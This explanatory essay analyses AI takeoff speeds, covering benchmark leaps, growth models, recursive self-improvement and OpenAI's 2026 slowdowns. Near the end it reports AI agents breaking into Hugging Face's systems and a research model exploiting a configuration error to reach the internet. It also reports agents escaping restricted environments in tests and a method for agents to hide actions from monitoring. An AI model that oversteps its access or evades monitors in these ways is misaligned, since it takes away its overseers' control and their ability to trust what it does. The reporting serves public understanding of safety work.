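Scores on some individual benchmarks have risen far more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper on the test. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%.

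That is the comparable figure, because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles and passes the model's moves back. The same model scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation does not regard even this score as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles lack the complexity of the real world. The 37-point gap between the two scores shows that better software around a model can sharply raise its ability without any change to the model.

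Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems, changed almost as much. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%. The two figures come from partly different problems, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

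A faulty problem can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, so some of the gain may come from the corrections, but they can hardly explain most of it. Models also differed widely on the corrected set. OpenAI's table, as reproduced by Vellum, gives 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

A third leap came in robotics. On RoboDojo, which tests how well a system controls a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. If so, this was a large gain in an ability Anthropic was not working on directly, and Christiano's argument gives little reason to expect such abilities to improve smoothly.

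### How both can be true

The formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index explains how sudden gains can accompany steady progress. It gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose *a* is 1 and ability rises two units at a time. One benchmark has questions of difficulty 3, and another has questions of difficulty 7.

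| Ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 73% | 5% |
| 6 | 95% | 27% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row, but the score on the easier benchmark rises 46 points in one step and 4 in another. The index estimates ability itself, so it can climb steadily while scores on one benchmark after another rise steeply and then level off. People usually design new benchmarks to be too hard for current systems, so scores start near zero, with the steep rise still to come.

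The same formula gives a rough check of whether progress on ARC-AGI-3 has been steady. If ability rises steadily, the odds of success, *P* / (1 − *P*), should multiply by the same factor every month. A score of 0.5% means odds of about 1 to 199. ARC Prize gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30% on 24 July, or odds of about 0.43 to 1, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on 3 September, or about 1.7 to 1. The odds roughly tripled each month in both intervals. Three scores from two companies are weak evidence, and the benchmark also rewards efficiency, so the formula fits it only loosely. Still, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is at least compatible with steady progress in ability.

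This would have been little help to a forecaster in March, who would have needed to know how difficult the benchmark was and how sharply it separated models, and could have learned neither from one score near zero. The steady trend becomes useful once systems have begun to succeed at a task, but by then scores may be only months from rising steeply. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that nobody knew which points on a smooth trend corresponded to important new abilities. Epoch AI's method partly answers this objection, but only for abilities that already have a test and that AI has begun to show.

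### What institutions have to react to

A regulator usually needs to know whether a system can do something specific, such as break into a power company's network or help somebody make a pathogen, more than how capable AI is on average. Single benchmarks come closer to measuring such abilities than an overall index does. GPT-6 Astra, which Lee scores at 166 overall, has separate scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. That six-point difference equals about five months of progress, so a single date for reaching a given level of ability would be wrong for particular subjects.

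Companies' own safety rules also use thresholds, which turn a small difference between models into a large difference in how a company has to treat them. OpenAI, for example, applies extra safeguards when a model meets a threshold in a specific area. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. TheZvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol did not. Yet IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra on one coding benchmark.

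Most jobs combine many tasks. Suppose a job has ten steps and a mistake at any of them spoils the result. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole job 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% a step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A small improvement on a benchmark of single steps may therefore determine whether a firm can leave the AI unsupervised. Before the AI is that reliable, even large benchmark gains may change the job little.

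Epoch AI's experience fits this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the organisation's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that top its index. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reaches a similar view. It defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. The model's ability is "jagged" because it can match experts on some tasks and still fall well behind people on others.

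So a government watching the labour market may see little for some time, while its security services already need to respond to a leap in hacking. Step 3 is about whether institutions have time, and we can't tell from a smooth index whether both labour and security institutions do.

### World output

None of this has yet appeared in world output. At today's growth rate, output rises by about 13% in four years, whereas Christiano's definition requires it to double in that time, so the most important test of his forecast is still to come. Yudkowsky also expects ordinary growth before a takeoff, so the figures don't yet support one forecast over the other.

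The fact that growth has not sped up yet is weak evidence that faster growth is far away. In Christiano's model, AI output triples every year. If it starts at a thousandth of human output, AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third. With ordinary growth of 3%, nobody could be sure of noticing the first two increases. Total growth reaches about 8% in the fourth year and about 18% in the fifth. AI output rises smoothly throughout, but a finance ministry that waited for the growth figures to look unusual would have a year or two of warning at most.

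## How fast a continuous takeoff could be

Christiano's model takes the speed of AI's growth as given. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate it from what goes into building AI. His 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumes that AI improves without jumps. Even so, his central estimate is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

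### Davidson's model

Davidson ranks AI systems by the effective compute that goes into training them:

effective compute = computing power × quality of algorithms

If a better algorithm reaches the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute has doubled. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, which Davidson weights by their economic value in 2022. Better AI then raises effective compute further in three ways. It attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs. It speeds up chip design, which makes computing cheaper. And it helps researchers find better algorithms.

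*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the model, treats the length of a takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every task than one that can do 20% of them. The speed is how fast effective compute grows during the takeoff. In the decade before the report, it had grown about tenfold a year in the largest training runs. Half of that growth, measured in powers of ten, came from higher spending. Davidson expected spending to grow more slowly during takeoff, as companies ran short of money and chips, but he expected help from AI to double the pace of progress in both chips and algorithms.

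| Estimate | Distance | Growth per year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10-fold | 100-fold | 6 months |
| Median | about 3,000-fold | about 20-fold | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 100-million-fold | about 3-fold | 16 years |

The distance is the least well-supported number here. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and tripling the size of an AI model takes roughly ten times the training computation. If a chimpanzee bred for usefulness still couldn't do 20% of human work, the distance might be only tenfold. But it could be larger, because AI has strengths that people lack, such as memorising vast amounts of text, and may do the first 20% by methods that don't lead to the rest. Davidson points out that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1700 without coming close to doing all of them.

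Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than three months, 25% to less than a year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten. He warned that these numbers were not robust. If AGI needed about 100,000 times less computation than his median guess, the chance of a takeoff within a year would rise to 40%. If takeoff is counted from the point when AI can do 20% of AI research, which he expected to come earlier, the chance that it takes less than three years falls to 30%.

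He thought superintelligence would probably follow AGI in less than a year unless people chose to go slower. Scott Alexander quotes an example of the reasoning on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now take two years to double the quality of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work, and that by the time of AGI the next doubling is a hundred times harder, or 4 million years of work. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a tenth of the computers that trained the first AGI could run about 100 million copies. If the work were divided evenly, they would finish it in two weeks, though the estimate in the example is about a month.

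Alexander also tried changing the model's settings. Most changes moved the date of AGI but didn't prevent the explosion. It disappeared if additional researchers working in parallel achieved almost nothing, or if the tasks AI could not do held up all the others. He thought such settings didn't match real economies, though he conceded that 100 million disembodied researchers would be an unusual workforce. The explosion also disappeared under the model's preset "conservative" settings, so it depends on a combination of guesses.

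The slides give the median doubling time of world output in the years before AI can do every task. It is 21 years a decade before that point, which is close to today's rate, and falls to 8.4 years five years before, 2.4 years two years before and about eight months in the last year. A rough interpolation puts this close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff on Christiano's definition. Real output would probably lag behind the model's, because the model assumes that people put each AI to work as soon as it exists.

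### Smooth curves that run away

Doubling times shrink in these simulations because better AI shortens the wait for the next improvement. Suppose AI's ability first doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1½ + … = 24 months

Yudkowsky's illustration of 1998 had this form, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits a version about computer chips to Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer, in 1985. There is no jump anywhere in the series. One smooth curve passes through every doubling, with *t* in months:

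*A* = 24 / (24 − *t*)

Ability is 1 at the start, 2 after 12 months, 4 after 18 and 8 after 21. In the first month it grows by about 4%. Someone who sees ability double in the first year might reasonably forecast another doubling by month 24. That forecast gives 3.4 at month 21, when ability is actually 8, and 3.8 at month 23, when it is actually 24.

This curve is one solution of an equation that economists use for growth that feeds on itself:

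d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *k* is a constant, and *r* measures how strongly current ability affects the pace of improvement. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the previous one, so small differences in *r* matter a great deal.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | End of the series, if the first doubling takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
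| 1.1 | 7% shorter | About 15 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 41 months |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 24 months |

The gradualist's best reply to Vinge was that the horizon recedes as people approach it. On a runaway curve, people may still see one doubling ahead, but each doubling takes less time. With *r* at 2, one doubling ahead is a year at the start and six weeks by month 21.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. He also thinks the equation makes a runaway look easier than it is, because it treats feedback as instantaneous. An AI that helps to design its successor has to wait for that successor to be trained. Ord calls the length of each such cycle the generation time. Suppose it is fixed at six months, and each generation's ability equals the previous generation's ability plus the square of that ability. Ability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806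 in two years, but it never reaches infinity, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Ord proves that a true runaway requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. He considers that very unlikely, since some steps will always take a minimum time.

Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up until the loop could go no faster, continue at a steady but much higher rate, and then level off. Growth would not become infinite, but that would not make its pace manageable. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, every year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

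### Forecasting with an uncertain rate

Steady growth is also hard to plan for, because METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on how far back its data go. Four months and seven months are two possible estimates.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.4 |
| 2 | 64-fold | 11-fold | 6 |
| 3 | 512-fold | 35-fold | 15 |
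| 5 | 32,768-fold | 380-fold | 86 |

If two forecasters agree that progress is smooth, but one expects the length of tasks AI can handle to double every seven months and the other every four, their forecasts for three years out differ about 15-fold. Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law and starts drafting when AI can handle tasks that take a person an hour. The law comes into force when AI can handle 11-hour tasks at the slower rate, or 64-hour tasks at the faster one.

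The disagreement looks smaller in calendar time. The 512-fold gain takes three years at one rate and five and a quarter at the other, less than twice as long. Legislators could allow for this gap by writing rules that take effect when an AI passes a particular test, whatever the date. This would help where they already know which abilities matter and have a test for them, but it would not help them foresee what a society with such systems will need. If doubling times are shrinking, the gain would come sooner than these estimates.

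### Thorstad's objection

All of this assumes that growth keeps going. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has shown it will then become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent by improving itself. He holds that such an extraordinary claim needs equally strong evidence. Rapid growth often stops. For example, a 1960 model fitted past population growth with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the world's population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

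His main reason for expecting AI to slow down is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. A working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022), adds an argument from bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster.

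He also rejects Bostrom's equation in which AI's resistance to improvement falls as its intelligence rises. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of the paper, Thorstad replies that successive hardware improvements have brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence over the past fifty years, so resistance has probably been rising.

The growth equations show how much the point about ideas can prove. Economists commonly write the pace of discovery as

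d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

where *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their basic productivity. *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and *β* is above zero if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down, as Thorstad says. But if AI does the research, a doubling of its efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. Ord shows that the exponent *r* then becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*, so progress accelerates whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. The question is whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

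Thorstad's own example of chips is a problem for his argument, because it shows that falling research productivity is compatible with a hardware runaway. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. The industry therefore had to double its effort roughly once for every five doublings of capacity. If chips did the research, effort would double with every doubling of capacity, about five times as often as was needed historically. The calculation doesn't show that a runaway is likely, because building chip factories takes years and chips will eventually meet physical limits.

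Economists have a similar dispute about economic output. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth is hard to avoid even under very conservative assumptions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that they reach this result only by assuming that gains from new ideas fully offset diminishing returns to everything else. Thorstad's demand for evidence is therefore still reasonable, and since 2025 economists have tried to provide some for AI software.

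### How strong the feedback is

The software version of the argument holds the stock of chips fixed and asks whether better algorithms alone could sustain the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if AI's progress would speed up even with no growth in researchers or computing power. They find that this happens when

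return to research × effect of AI's ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI's ability > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to 1. They measure the effect of algorithms on ability with Epoch AI's index, on which tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. How much a more able AI adds to research is almost unmeasured, so they calculate how large this effect would have to be. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's researchers 15% more productive.

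Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made programmers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. Self-reported gains are probably too high, so the shortfall is probably larger. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

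This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also cite a later estimate, by Anson Ho, of tenfold for all the methods that go into a model. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% that they think AI already provides. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and if total effort is rising much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less improvement. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and conclude that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

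Even a reading above the threshold might reflect only a spurt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because such agents have so far mostly found the low-hanging fruit. Progress could stall on whatever AI can't do, or AI could become excellent at tasks with checkable answers, including algorithm design, but improve slowly at the rest. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

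Ord has a more basic objection to all such measurements. Whether growth runs away depends on the whole future relationship between ability and the pace of improvement, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule it out without strong assumptions about the rest of that relationship. He would still count a strong reading as some evidence, and he suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least let regulators see whether those times are getting shorter.

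In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI could exist without runaway progress, because even if AIs built their successors without human help, each generation could improve on the last by less.

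### From the laboratory to the world

Davidson separates the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact. He expected that, if AI remains under control, its use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, compared with three years for its abilities to develop. Companies take time to reorganise, workers resist, and people will be wary of handing over decisions. Politics has already slowed the building of AI. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Institutions can therefore cause delays, which makes step 3 of the gradualist argument stronger than the curves suggest.

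The same delay weakens step 2, because it hides what the newest systems can do. Ord adds that if AI speeds up its own development, companies may make larger jumps between released models, even on a smooth underlying curve. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by models in between. Davidson expected that a company able to automate its own research would be tempted to use its best AI for that research before selling it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

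Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, prefers to judge takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, because that is closer to what people outside AI companies will notice. On the fast view, software improves itself for months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or even days. On the slow view, AI first has to automate the factories that supply it, so physical technology visibly changes earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She notes that a graph of AI's capabilities would rise rapidly but smoothly throughout.

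Davidson put the chance of missing the warning at about 15%. In that case, AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, the equivalent of automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, when it first became able to disempower humanity.

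## OpenAI's plan to make the takeoff gradual

Davidson's estimates describe how fast AI might take off if developers use each advance as soon as they can. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought developers could influence the speed. In February 2023, he published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which set out OpenAI's strategy for making the arrival of AGI gradual. This strategy is the best-known attempt to base a plan on a gradual takeoff, and OpenAI had to act on it in 2026.

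### Releasing AI in stages

Altman defined AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He expected powerful AI to make the world change much faster, and he thought people would cope better if they could adjust a little at a time. OpenAI would therefore release each system, learn from how people used and misused it, and then release a stronger one. Policymakers would see the benefits and harms for themselves and could write rules while the stakes were low. Altman particularly wanted to avoid people having only one chance to get things right.

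He made few forecasts. He wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far and that the best decisions would depend on the path the technology took, so planning in a vacuum was very difficult. He relied on steps 2 and 3 of the gradualist argument, that weaker systems show what is coming and that institutions have time to respond. If both hold, people can work out much of the plan along the way.

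The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI used to see AGI as a sudden breakthrough. The company now blames that view for its "outsized caution" in 2019, when it temporarily withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history, saying the company released GPT-2 in stages and was already following a step-by-step approach.

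Altman wrote that even if the transition started slowly, it would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages", because AGI might speed up its own development. He therefore thought that leading developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, if only to give society time to adapt. He also suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use to create new models.

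### Why sooner might be safer

The most disputed passage of the plan, which the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes, covers whether AGI comes soon or far in the future and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought AGI soon with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
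| AGI soon | Safest, in Altman's view, with time to learn from working systems | Little time to prepare before AGI or after it |
| AGI far off | Time before and after AGI, but harder to bring about | Time to prepare before AGI, then little time to correct mistakes |

Like Bostrom, Altman measured takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors. He did not say how many months or years would count as slow.

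*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post by two people outside OpenAI, gives a fuller version of the argument. Neither entirely accepted it, but they wanted to give critics the strongest case to respond to. They concede that a slow takeoff looks safer if AGI arrives later, because people would have more time before AGI and just as much after it. But they argue that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer AGI takes to arrive.

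Some invented figures show what this claim has to achieve. Suppose that AGI soon leads to catastrophe 10% of the time if the takeoff is slow and 40% of the time if it is fast. Distant AGI, with more time to prepare, lowers these risks to 5% and 30%. If AGI soon has a 70% chance of a slow takeoff, its overall risk is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%

Distant AGI is riskier than AGI built soon only if its chance of a slow takeoff is below 44%. So someone can agree that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely but still prefer to wait, if the effect is small.

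One reason to expect a large effect is that developers may find it harder to coordinate later. When the two outsiders wrote, only a handful of laboratories were at the frontier. All were Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. AI development also needed so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it. New competitors, including Chinese ones, might make it harder to agree to slow down.

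The other reason is compute overhang, which is computing power that is available but unused. Suppose that the largest affordable training run triples in size every year. If laboratories train a new AI each year, they use 3, 9 and then 27 times as much computing power as today, and people see each AI along the way. If the laboratories pause for three years, their next AI can use 27 times as much computing power as today's. Society gets three more years to prepare but then has to adapt to three years of growth at once.

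One reader asked why an early AGI should mean less spare computing power, since companies would still be able to spend much more. If AGI needed only a modest training run, they could scale it up enormously as soon as they had it. The argument therefore works best as a comparison between ten years of steady research and ten years in which research stops while chips improve. It does not show that AGI in five years is safer than AGI after fifteen years of continuous work.

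A commenter on the reconstruction estimated the effect of a shorter pause, guessing that algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to progress. If researchers stop for six months, hardware keeps improving, so they make up about three of those months once they restart. The pause gains six months now but loses three later, when AI is more powerful. It is worthwhile if a month during the takeoff is worth less than two months now.

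The two outsiders think that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers could then study very powerful systems directly, regulators tend to act only after something has happened, and people learn to live with AI by using it. The outsiders also expect developers to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which requires small steps between generations. Another commenter thought that a month during the takeoff was worth ten earlier ones for safety research. In that case, the six-month pause would lose the equivalent of thirty months. Whether to pause depends on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

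### Can a company choose the speed?

Another commenter wrote that "you can't just choose 'slow takeoff'", because the speed depends mostly on the technology and a company can at best bring AGI forward somewhat. One of the outsiders agreed. If they are right, a company that hurries in the hope of a slow takeoff will get AGI sooner, but the takeoff may still be fast.

A defender of hurrying compared two possible worlds. In the first, the technology allows a fast takeoff and it is hard to make AI do what people intend, so humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if companies wait and no chance if they hurry. In the second, spare computing power matters and safety is merely tricky, so hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% with waiting. The result depends almost entirely on the guess of 50%. The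 calculation also leaves out a world where researchers can make AI safe but need a long time to do it, in which case hurrying would be a mistake.

Altman's conduct does not fit the overhang argument well. Readers pointed out that he was raising money to manufacture AI chips, which would add to the computing power available. He could reply that chips create an overhang only if nobody trains AI on them, so a company that trains on each chip as it arrives gets steady growth. But this reply fails if developers slow down, as he said they probably should. If they limited the computing power used to train each new model while factories kept making chips, the limit itself would create an overhang. Companies could use the extra chips to serve customers, then switch them to training when the limit ended.

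Limits on chip production would avoid this. One commenter thought they would be much easier to coordinate than limits on software, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. OpenAI is instead helping to add hardware. Its August 2026 newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, also announced that the company had joined a project to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in Ohio.

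How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. If the available computing power triples every year, it grows by about 4% in two weeks and 14% in six weeks, so pauses of that length hardly add to the overhang. A pause long enough for a legislature to pass a law would add noticeably more.

### A singularity in small steps

In June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started and that humanity was "past the event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. Vinge had expected people to lose sight of the future at such a boundary. Altman claimed that life past it was much less weird than it seemed it should be.

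He thought this would continue because people get used to each advance. People who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He concluded that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that progress follows one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back.

The mathematics is right for an exponential. If a quantity doubles every year and now stands at 1, it gained just under 1 over the last five years and will gain 31 over the next five. The proportions will be the same five years from now, so the steep part never arrives. This is another version of the reply that Vinge's horizon recedes as people approach it.

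But Altman also says AI might let researchers do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". In that case progress would be faster than the old exponential, and the early years would be a poor guide to the later ones. He calls the help that AI already gives AI researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

His evidence that people will adapt is also weaker than it looks. He writes that people can adapt to almost anything, and mentions how jobs changed after the Industrial Revolution. But getting used to a technology is different from governing it. Voters who no longer find a new ability remarkable may be less likely to demand a law about it, so the same adaptation that makes the singularity feel gentle could slow the response that step 3 requires.

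The essay's own timings raise the same difficulty. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and a new social contract to emerge from gradual changes that will seem big "when we look back in a few decades". Yet he imagines that around 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Institutions that need decades to change would still be adapting to old breakthroughs after many new ones had arrived.

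The blogger TheZvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince people that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Altman does qualify his optimism by saying that the best path may be to work out first how to make AI reliably pursue what people collectively want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He does not say how long the first step might take, or what should happen if someone builds superintelligence before it is finished.

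Altman was still optimistic a year later. On 25 July 2026 he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", which he expected to be hugely positive. Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute this remark in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that, for the first time in more than a decade, he had begun to think about what comes after superintelligent AI. His strategy had always been mainly about the transition.

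### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the plan to an imagined statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. This raises the question of whether OpenAI would slow down when the time came.

In 2026 OpenAI briefly slowed its model development. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Early tests also suggested that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks without human help. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and more delays followed. The announcement may have been the first time a leading laboratory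 had committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about its cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Company | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
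| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large dataset, for its next flagship | At least six weeks, from November to January |

These events give step 3 some support. A weaker system caused an alarming but limited accident, and the company changed its methods within weeks. OpenAI cut some research systems off from the internet, began requiring evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its largest run only after new safety and security requirements were in place. This is roughly how Altman had hoped people would learn from less powerful AI.

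But OpenAI had time for these repairs only because it stopped work, at what it called great cost and delay to its research. The steady trend provided a warning, but the company still had to decide to act on it, and another developer could have carried on. In August Anthropic said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In February, Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause.

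A two-week pause gives engineers enough time to isolate a network, but not always enough to find every weakness. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, which led to the 11-day pause. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

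The pauses did not prevent rapid releases either. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, about two weeks after the August announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

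Holding back a finished model out of caution conflicts with the 2023 strategy because it weakens step 2. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that delaying a release does not slow the growth of AI's abilities, because the company keeps building. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, would slow it. A delay gives testers more time, but it also widens the gap between the systems inside a company and those the public has seen. The two outsiders had warned in their reconstruction that this makes the next release a bigger jump for society.

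### Slowing everyone at once

OpenAI's pauses affected only OpenAI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need "the option to buy time" as companies come close to automating AI research. It argues that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical or political tools to slow everyone down together. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. People who expected a gradual takeoff to leave institutions enough time would have little reason to ask for this.

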